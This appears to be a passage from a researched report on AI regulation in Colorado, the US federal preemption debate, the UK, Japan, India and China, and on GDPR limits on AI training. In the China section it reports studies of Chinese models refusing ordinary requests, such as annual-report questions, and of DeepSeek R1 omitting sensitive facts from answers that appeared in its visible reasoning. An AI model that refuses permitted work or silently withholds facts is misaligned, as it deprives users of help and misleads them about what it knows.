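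Three days later the court approved an agreement that both xAI and Weiser had requested. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, xAI would wait to seek an injunction until the state had adopted final rules under the 2024 law or any replacement, and would then have 28 days to file. Weiser would not enforce the law or investigate violations until 14 days after the court ruled on that request.

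On 14 May Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which dropped the parts of the 2024 law that businesses had fought hardest. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments among the parts left out.

In the Denver supermarket's case, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) would require the Lyon firm to tell the chain what the software is for, what kinds of data it learned from, what its known limits are and how to review its output. The chain must post a clear notice that it uses the software. If the software materially influences a rejection, the chain has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer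 must have the authority to overrule the software, must look at the original evidence and must not simply default to the software's output. Both companies must keep records for at least three years.

None of this requires the Lyon firm to test for bias, which the EU will require from December 2027. But the supermarket must explain an unfavourable decision without being asked, while in the EU the applicant has to request an explanation. The Colorado duties also start 11 months earlier.

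Applicants may not be able to rely on them at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the office must normally give a company the chance to fix a violation. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement of the new law was on hold because of the xAI case. If the attorney general adopts the final rules at the end of December and xAI files at the end of January, the state could not act until 14 days after the court ruled. xAI's case is now weaker, though, because legislators have removed the discrimination duties at its centre.

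The role of federal pressure in the retreat is disputable. LexBlog attributes the substance of the rewrite mainly to business lobbying and the governor's working group, both of which predate the federal campaign, and says the campaign sped up the final stage. The dates support this, since Polis had asked for changes two years before the Justice Department got involved.

### The fight over preemption, from 2025 to the summer of 2026

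Federal law can override state law, which is called *preemption*. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Opposition to the idea was weaker than the vote suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for the ban, voted to remove it. Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed later that year.

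Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He ordered the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states on the list. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. He also told the heads of the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to look for ways existing federal law might override state rules.

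In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework recommending that Congress override state laws that unduly burden AI, stop states from regulating how companies develop models, and create no new federal AI regulator. States would keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection, and could still decide how their own agencies use AI.

On 4 June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, followed with a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would impose federal duties on frontier developers in exchange for a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, much as California requires. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reported that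 the override focused on state laws that specifically regulate model development. On that reading, it would suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act but leave most of Colorado's law on decisions made with AI in place.

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, thought it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock judged its preemption so sweeping that the draft as written would do more harm than good.

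On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which provides for independent audits and transparency reports. Senators were meanwhile negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals.

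### What an executive order can do to a state law

An executive order cannot repeal or suspend a state law. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law, but only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can make federal law of that kind. Trump's order reflects this limit by instructing his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The order also requires agencies to carry it out consistently with existing law.

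The president can, however, make it expensive for a state to keep its law. He has three main ways of doing this:

- **Lawsuits.** The Justice Department can sue a state or join a company's case, but a judge decides. One of the order's suggested arguments is that states unconstitutionally regulate commerce beyond their borders. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how farmers must house pigs whose meat is sold in the state, even though most of the farmers were elsewhere.
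- **Money.** Agencies can attach conditions to grants only as far as Congress has allowed, and courts can strike down conditions that exceed that authority. A state that depends on the money may still back down before a court decides.
- **Agency rulings.** The order's theory is that a state law requiring a model to alter truthful outputs forces companies to deceive consumers, which the FTC Act prohibits. An FTC policy statement can announce that theory, but it does not bind courts. The FCC would need to show that Congress gave it power over AI models at all, and its main job is regulating communications networks.

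The theory about truthful outputs also has a factual problem, because Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and did not require them to falsify anything. That may be why Trump claimed in his order only that the law "may even force" false results. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a federal proposal in July still singled out the Colorado law, two months after the state had repealed it.

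Federal support does not always help a company block a state AI law, as a case in Minnesota shows. The state banned AI "nudification", the generation of realistic intimate images from ordinary pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued five days before the ban took effect on 1 August 2026, and the Justice Department supported it (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling does not settle whether the ban violates free speech. xAI appealed on 4 September, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

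### The bills of December 2026 and the November elections

Three bills or drafts were before Congress in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues describe a shared design, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange for advanced models to be evaluated and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What distinguishes it |
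|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations check models, and there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |

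The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research done by AI systems. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem.

The terms of the debate changed between June and December. Obernolte and Trahan had offered to give up the states' powers in exchange for a federal law, but Trahan's revised bill drops that offer. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Part of the reason is who wrote the bills. Four of the five main sponsors are Democrats, and Obernolte is not formally on the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

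Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Republican leaders will then be unable to pass a ban on state AI laws in a party-line budget bill, as the House did in 2025. Any preemption of state laws will need Democratic votes, and Democrats will probably demand substantial federal rules in return.

The elections did not make a federal AI law likely, however. Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto any bill, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed also expires when the new one meets on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

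### One national standard or fifty state experiments

Supporters of a single national standard point out that a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If New York demands something that Texas does not, the company will usually do it for all its customers, so the strictest state in effect legislates for the others, whose voters had no say. Complying with many different laws also costs money, which is hardest on start-ups because they have the least. Trump's order uses both points to support a larger argument, that the United States is in a race with its adversaries and must avoid delay. Some people who worry about catastrophic risks also want national rules, because only the federal government has the intelligence agencies and classified information to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

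The claim about cost is weakest for frontier models. California and New York exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties, and their laws are so similar that a company could satisfy both by using one framework and meeting the shorter reporting deadline. The claim is stronger for laws like Colorado's, which can apply to a small vendor of hiring software, but employers already deal with different state laws on wages, leave and discrimination.

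The case for letting states experiment goes back to the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Supporters add that Congress is slow. Five states passed the laws described above while Congress was still debating drafts. If one state makes a mistake, others can avoid it, and Congress can eventually copy what works, as Obernolte and Trahan did with California's safety frameworks.

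Colorado is a weak example for this view. Legislators passed a law, postponed it and replaced it before any company had to comply, so other states learned how strongly businesses objected but not whether the law would have reduced discrimination. California's law is a better test because it has been in force since January 2026, and Congress can study the frameworks that companies have published under it.

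Most of the disagreement is about which rules would apply after Congress overrode state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a safety group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told ArcaMax that "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts". A federal rule as strong as the state laws it displaced would give companies certainty with little loss of protection, but people would lose protection if the rule were weak or came later. The ban that the House passed in 2025 would have suspended state laws with no federal rules in their place. The December bills avoid this by setting a federal minimum that states can exceed, but companies may then still face different rules in different states.

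A reasonable compromise would be for Congress to write exclusive rules for training and testing frontier models, once a capable federal regulator exists, and leave uses such as hiring to the states. The June draft was close to this, but critics doubted that its override of state law was that narrow and that its federal duties were strong enough.

### The United Kingdom: existing regulators

The UK government decided in a 2023 white paper not to create an AI regulator. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. The medicines regulator, for instance, handles AI in medical devices, and the Financial Conduct Authority handles AI in banks. The principles have no statutory force. Ministers promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced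 an AI bill.

The hiring software would still face scrutiny in Britain. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited providers of AI recruitment tools and published the results in November 2024. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that some guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted nearly all of them. The regulator could do this because the tools used personal data, and data protection law applies to companies whether or not there is an AI law.

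The approach works less well for systems that no regulator is clearly responsible for, such as general-purpose models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests these models but has no statutory power to demand access to them, so it depends on developers' cooperation. Britain has some of the strongest technical expertise of any government but little legal power to act on what its testers find.

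### Japan: a general statute without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. The act set up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan national AI policy. Companies have a duty to cooperate with that policy, but there is no fine for refusing. The government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, then give guidance and publish what it learns.

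Japan's government used this approach in January 2026, when users of X were getting Grok to make sexualised images of real people. The Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards and warned that it would consider further measures if X did not. Minnesota's legislature responded to the same kind of tool with penalties of $500,000, and the EU added a ban to the AI Act. Requests are faster than legislation and work well with companies that value their relations with ministries. A foreign company that cares less about those relations can ignore a request, unless the company is breaking one of Japan's ordinary laws, such as those on copyright, defamation or obscenity.

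### India: guidelines, with binding rules for particular problems

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its AI governance guidelines in November 2025. They contain seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", and conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now because existing laws on information technology, data protection and crime can deal with most harms. They also propose a governance group to coordinate ministries and an AI Safety Institute to provide technical advice.

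In March 2024 the ministry had briefly tried a much stricter approach, advising large platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry withdrew the requirement within two weeks. It could do this quickly because an advisory needs no vote in parliament.

India does impose binding rules on problems it considers urgent. Since February 2026, platforms have had to label realistic AI-generated audio and video, and to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36. This gives social media companies less time to take down a deepfake than they have almost anywhere else. Chatbot providers in India still have no general duty to assess their models' risks.

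## Approval and content control before release: China

China has in practice required permission for AI models since August 2023, whereas India's government withdrew its requirement within two weeks. A company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the public in mainland China must first test it against an official list of risks and complete a filing with the internet regulator. The list is used both to protect users from harms such as discrimination and leaks of personal information and to control political speech, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system.

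### The rules since 2022

Chinese regulators have written rules for one kind of AI product after another, and a chatbot now falls under most of them at once.

The algorithm recommendation provisions came first, in March 2022. They cover software that decides what people see, such as news feeds, short-video apps, search rankings and online shops. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview of the rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026), lists the main duties. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations, and companies may not use what they know about customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also assess the services' security and register the algorithm with the authorities (*algorithm filing*).

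The deep synthesis provisions followed in January 2023 and cover software that generates text, voices, music, images or virtual people. They extended algorithm filing to companies that supply the technology for another company's service. If a video app buys its voice-cloning software from another firm, both may have to file.

Seven Chinese central government departments issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which have been in force since 15 August 2023. Article 9 makes a provider legally responsible as a *producer* of online content. A chatbot company is therefore responsible for its chatbot's replies much as if it had written them, unlike a social network, which mostly hosts what other people write.

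Rules that took effect in September 2025 require AI-generated content to have a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one inside the file. The hidden label helps the authorities trace where the content came from.

All of these are departmental rules, which rank below statutes. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, put AI into national law for the first time, according to the University of Turku. Its AI provisions are general and cover support for research, ethics rules and stronger risk assessment.

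In April 2026, ten departments told organisations working on AI to set up ethics committees, and required a further expert review for systems that can influence public opinion or people's emotions, or that make safety-critical decisions on their own. The same month, five departments issued measures on "human-like" services, such as companion chatbots, which took effect in July. Providers may not pass users' conversations to third parties (GMT8 Press, *Personified interactive service providers are not allowed to provide user interaction data*, 2026). The December 2025 draft of the measures required a person to take over the conversation if a user mentioned suicide or self-harm (Yang, *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore’s Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*).

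China may eventually add a general AI law to these rules. On 3 November 2026 an official of the state planning agency said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The government has not set a date.

### One chatbot, from training data to filing

The Interim Measures require a company training a general-purpose chatbot for the public to prevent banned content, but they don't specify how to prove that it has done so. The details are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to file.

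The checks begin with the training data. Before the start-up copies a website, it must examine a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect anything from that source. So if 60 out of 1,000 sampled pages from an overseas forum contained banned material, the start-up could not collect any of the forum, even the harmless pages. It must repeat the check after collecting the data and then filter everything that remains. It must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. It also needs people's consent to train on their personal information, and a record of users' authorisation to train on what they type.

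The start-up then has to build its own tests. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of socialist core values, discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of individuals' rights, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medical information. The start-up needs:

- a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week
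- at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks
- at least 500 questions that the chatbot must refuse
- at least 500 questions that the chatbot must not refuse

At least 90% of the answers sampled must be free of all 31 risks.

The last set of questions prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing every question about politics. Such a chatbot would give no banned answers, but it would fail because this set must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. The standard's drafters worked from a February 2024 technical document, which required a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a bank of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a bank it should answer.

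Some requests are easy to classify. The chatbot should refuse to write a leaflet calling for the government's overthrow, and it should explain how the National People's Congress works. A question about the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 is much harder. Under the standard, a model must refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content. But the start-up is legally responsible for the answer, and an unnecessary refusal is much less risky for it than a banned reply.

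After completing its assessment, the start-up files through the local office of the internet regulator. The filing works much like a licence, and local regulators have acted against services that launched without one. Beijing's officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). If the start-up had built its product on another company's filed model, it would only have needed to register the product locally.

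The latest official count is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the internet regulator dated 20 November. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that use filed models. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services at the end of 2025, so the regulator added 497 in ten months, more than the 446 it added in all of 2025. The notice counts only completed filings, so it doesn't show how many companies failed or gave up.

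### Duties after launch

The chatbot must display its model's name and filing number. The start-up has to employ staff to monitor the service, handle complaints, and retest the model after important updates. Users must be able to stop the company from training on their conversations, and the standard suggests putting this setting no more than four clicks from the main screen.

Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a company whose chatbot produces illegal content must stop it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report the matter to the authorities. If a user does something illegal with the chatbot, the company must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the activity. The standard adds automatic checks on what people type, with suspension for those who repeatedly enter banned material. These duties are separate from the state's wider powers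 to demand data from companies.

The controls also apply to models that run on a phone without a server. The standard requires a regularly updated keyword filter on the device and safety logs that the phone can upload or export.

Penalties under the Interim Measures range from a warning to suspension of the service, and violations can also bring fines or criminal charges under other laws. Authorities also run enforcement campaigns. The first phase of one against the misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to the July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. These totals do not separate fraud and pornography from political material.

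### Who is exempt

The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A bank does not have to file an assistant built for its own staff, nor a university a model trained for research, nor a Chinese company a chatbot sold only in Brazil, but they must still comply with other laws, including the Personal Information Protection Law. The measures also do not cover models that a ministry or police force uses internally.

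Some services offered to the public are also exempt from filing, because Article 17 requires it only for those with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". An app that removes the background from product photographs might not need to file, though its provider would still have to follow the content rules. The measures do not mention companies that publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, for others to download. The regulator can ask other agencies to take technical measures against services run from abroad, which in practice means blocking them.

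### Protecting users and controlling political content

Most of the duties serve one of two aims, and the wording usually shows which.

| Aim | Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting users | Interim Measures, Article 10 | Prevent minors' "overreliance or addiction" |
| Protecting users | Interim Measures, Article 11 | Collect no unnecessary personal information, and let people see, correct or delete their data |
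| Protecting users | Interim Measures, Article 12, and the 2025 labelling rules | Label AI-generated content |
| Controlling political content | Interim Measures, Article 4(1) | "Uphold the Core Socialist Values" |
| Controlling political content | Interim Measures, Article 4(1) | Generate nothing that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability |

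Article 4(1) also bans terrorist content, obscenity, ethnic hatred and "fake and harmful information". Most governments would accept the first three as legitimate targets, but the fourth could cover a fake bank website or an accurate report that officials deny. Similarly, a hidden label that helps to expose a fraudulent video can also help to trace a satirical one.

China's content rules may overlap heavily with ordinary safety rules. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested Chinese and foreign models against the Chinese rules. Models from outside China complied in 88.6% of cases when the testers simply asked the question, but in only 61.4% when the testers also told the model to play a dangerous character and forbade it to refuse. The first figure is probably high because American and European developers already train their models to avoid violence,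 hatred and crime.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

The best evidence on the rules about political content comes from *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), in which Liu, Yu and colleagues tested ten models. They gave each model the same request set in China, a foreign country and a fictional place, changing nothing else. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China than the other two. A model that was only cautious about politics in general would have refused all three at similar rates.

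When Liu and colleagues varied the purpose of the request, Chinese models were more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found the same priority among Chinese social media censors, who often left criticism online but removed posts that could bring people onto the streets. The models were less selective and also refused some requests for criticism that involved no organising.

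DeepSeek differed from OpenAI's models more in which subjects it refused than in how often it refused. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports repeated tests of models with material from Wikipedia, run from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (1.2%) and GPT-4.1 (3.9%). The subjects it refused most included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

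Refusals can also appear in work unrelated to politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about companies' annual reports. Eight models from Chinese providers refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts, or 0.08%, and no other model refused. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Although refusals were rare, an analyst could not easily predict which reports would cause one.

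*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek's R1 model on 646 politically sensitive prompts in Chinese, run in February and March 2025. Sometimes the company's service returned only an error message. In other cases the model answered but left out sensitive facts that it had mentioned in its visible reasoning.

The error messages and the omissions probably come from different mechanisms. A company can put a filter around a model on its own servers, which does not affect people who download the model. It can also train the restriction into the weights, so that downloaded copies have it too. *R1dacted* (2025) describes censorship that remained when researchers ran R1 on their own machines. Liu and colleagues could not separate the two mechanisms in their experiments, but they also found the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries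 in models with downloadable weights.

Chinese models differ in how much they censor. The R1dacted researchers gave QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model from the same period as R1, 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13, most of them about the 1989 protests. Choosing prompts that R1 had censored makes R1 look unusually strict, but the results still show that two companies under the same regulator released models that behaved very differently. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), researchers tested 19 models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China and concluded that political censorship explained part of the results for two Chinese developers. Ten of the 19 models treated such claims much like any other political topic.

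None of these studies proves that the filing rules cause the refusals. Liu and colleagues say so about their own comparison, because Chinese models also differ from foreign ones in their training data and design. The rules are still a plausible cause, because the refusals mostly concern China's own politics, as one would expect from Article 4(1), and providers have to test for such content before filing. The QwQ result suggests that companies have some choice about how to comply, at least in the weights they publish.

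### Whether the rules slow Chinese developers

The argument that they do starts from time and cost. Two months is a long wait in an industry where companies may release several models a year, and the Chengdu start-up must also pay people to write thousands of questions and update them every month. The 5% rule can also exclude useful training data. These burdens are heavier for a small company than for Alibaba, which helped draft the standard along with Huawei, DeepSeek and others.

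Companies may not bear the full burden of the standard, though. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it unclear how far the authorities could enforce the stricter parts, given the intense competition and rapid releases in China's AI industry.

The main counterevidence is that Chinese companies have built strong models under these rules and released many of them openly. Yang quotes Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who told Congress that the models DeepSeek released in January 2025 were comparable to the best American ones available in the summer of 2024. By that estimate, DeepSeek was about half a year behind almost 18 months after the Interim Measures took effect.

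The wider industry is growing too. Cao's *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (2026) reported that generative AI had 602 million users in China in December 2025, up 141.7% in a year. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reported 55,000 new companies in those six months. Both figures are weak evidence of how much the rules burden companies, because Chinese services compete for those users without many of their foreign rivals, and a new company may be just a small team whose app runs on another company's filed model.

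China's strong models show that content control does not make advanced AI impossible, but they are much weaker evidence that it does not hold companies back. The filing requirement applies when a company offers a service to the public, so DeepSeek could train a model, test it internally and improve it without waiting for the regulator. Any delay the rules cause should therefore appear more in consumer products than in benchmark scores. No one can observe how fast Chinese companies would have moved without the rules, and American limits on chip exports, state funding and the supply of engineers also affect their pace.

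A more direct test would compare the time from a model's open release to its launch as a public service in China with the same interval for the company's products abroad. A long delay only in China would suggest that the filing process was responsible, although the company could also have commercial reasons to launch elsewhere first.

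## Personal data law as a limit on AI

In the EU, anyone who trains a model on information about people must comply with the GDPR, but no authority checks the training data before the model's release, whereas Chinese regulators in effect do. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, does not mention AI, but it covers almost any computer processing of personal data, so scraping photographs of people for a neural network falls under the same rules as keeping a customer list.

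Suppose a start-up in Boston copies 100 million captioned photographs from public social media profiles to train an image generator, which it plans to sell worldwide. It may later use the same photographs to build a facial recognition tool. The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so it would apply to the start-up once it sold the generator there.

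### Lawful basis and the three-step test

The start-up needs a *lawful basis*, one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows the use of personal data. It cannot realistically ask millions of strangers for consent. It has no contract with them, no legal duty to use their pictures and no public task to perform, and it does not need the pictures to save anyone's life. The remaining ground is *legitimate interests*, which lets companies use personal data without consent if they pass a three-step test.

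The main guidance on applying the test to AI is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024). The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, consists mainly of the EU's national privacy regulators. Applied to the start-up, the steps are:

1. **Is the interest legitimate?** It must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a commercial image generator would probably pass.
2. **Is the processing necessary?** The start-up must have no less intrusive way to reach the same goal. It would have to explain why licensed stock photographs, or far fewer pictures, would not do.
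3. **Do people's interests outweigh the company's?** This depends on what people could reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is and what harm could follow. Someone who posted a beach photograph for friends in 2014 probably did not expect it to train a commercial product.

A company can improve its chances at the third step by, for example, skipping websites that forbid scraping or letting people object before training starts. The opinion leaves regulators to decide each case. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues wrote in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that companies welcomed the confirmation that legitimate interests could cover AI but had hoped for more practical answers.

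In May 2025 a German court, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Its preliminary ruling accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in doing so. Meta had told its users about the plan and given them a way to object. The start-up's case is weaker because it has no contact with the people in its photographs, and most of them will never learn that it has their pictures.

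### Purpose limitation and sensitive data

Under the principle of *purpose limitation*, an organisation must collect personal data for a stated purpose and may not reuse it in an incompatible way. A photo-storage service that wanted to train a model on customers' backups would have to consider how closely training relates to storage, what customers expect and what harm they could suffer. The start-up collected its pictures for training, so it would face this problem later, if it wanted to use them for something else. For example, if its stated purpose was to build an image generator, it could not simply reuse the pictures for face recognition.

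Face recognition would also trigger the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data. Article 9 prohibits the use of data that reveals things like ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, and of biometric data used to identify people, unless an exception applies. A photograph is not automatically biometric data, but a template that software extracts from it to identify someone is. Exceptions include explicit consent and information that people have clearly made public themselves. However, someone who posts a selfie has not published a template, and other people may have posted some of the pictures of them.

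The image generator may also breach Article 9, because 100 million photographs will include some of people in hospital beds and at political rallies. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive items, Article 9's prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. On a strict reading, this makes almost any large scrape of the web illegal unless an exception applies. Regulators have not enforced it that strictly against AI developers.

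### Deleting a person from a trained model

People can ask a company to erase their data if, for example, it used the data unlawfully or they have successfully objected to its use. The start-up can easily delete a woman's picture from its dataset. Deleting her from the model is much harder, because training adjusts millions or billions of numbers slightly for each picture, and the same numbers hold what the model learned from all the others. The start-up has three options:

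- It can retrain the model without her picture, which certainly works but could cost as much as the original training.
- It can use *machine unlearning*, further training meant to make the model forget her. This is cheaper, but it can damage the model's other abilities, and it is difficult to prove that nothing remains.
- It can filter the output, so that the model does not produce her likeness on request. The information stays in the model.

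A public figure asked OpenAI to correct a wrong birth date that ChatGPT kept giving. According to a complaint that the campaign group noyb filed in Austria in 2024, OpenAI replied that it could block certain outputs but could not correct the date.

The right to erasure extends to a model only if the model itself contains personal data, and regulators have disagreed about whether models do. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data. Later that year the EDPB took the stricter view that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, or of getting that data through ordinary queries, is insignificant. The evidence supports the EDPB's view, since researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce names and contact details from their training data.

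The EDPB also said that when a company has trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete the unlawfully processed data or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or even the model. A business that buys a model must make reasonable checks on how the developer trained it. The GDPR does not apply to the later use of a truly anonymous model, so a company could use such a model lawfully even if the training broke the law.

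### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first regulator to act against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service in late April, after adding privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

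Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). It also found that OpenAI had given users too little information and had not notified the regulator of the March 2023 breach. The Garante ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It did not decide whether legitimate interests could have justified the training.

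The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The judge ruled only on jurisdiction, without examining the alleged violations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the Garante began its investigation, so any national regulator could act. By the time the Garante signed its decision in November 2024, OpenAI had been running its European business from Ireland for more than eight months.

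The annulment did not settle whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully, and that question is now mainly for the Irish regulator. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* argues that European enforcement has a structural weakness. The complaint is reasonable, since a company can change its regulator during an investigation by opening an office elsewhere. But the rule was created because a single lead regulator also protects companies from 27 separate fines for the same conduct.

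Companies with no EU establishment do not get this protection. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly for lacking a legal basis. Such companies are protected instead by their distance from the EU, as the next case shows.

### Clearview AI: fines that nobody collected

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from social media and other websites, converts the faces into templates, and sells searches of this collection to police forces and other government agencies. An officer uploads a picture and gets back matching photographs with links to where they appeared. In May 2021 campaign groups complained to regulators in five European countries, and the Dutch regulator also acted later.

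| Regulator | Decision | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | Just over £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Austria | May 2023 | No fine, but an order to delete the complainant's data |
| Netherlands | May 2024, announced that September | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for continued violations |

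The reasoning was similar everywhere. According to TechCentral.ie, the Dutch regulator compared Clearview's templates to fingerprints and found that no exception to the ban on biometric data applied. Clearview had also not told people they were in its database and did not cooperate when they asked to see their data.

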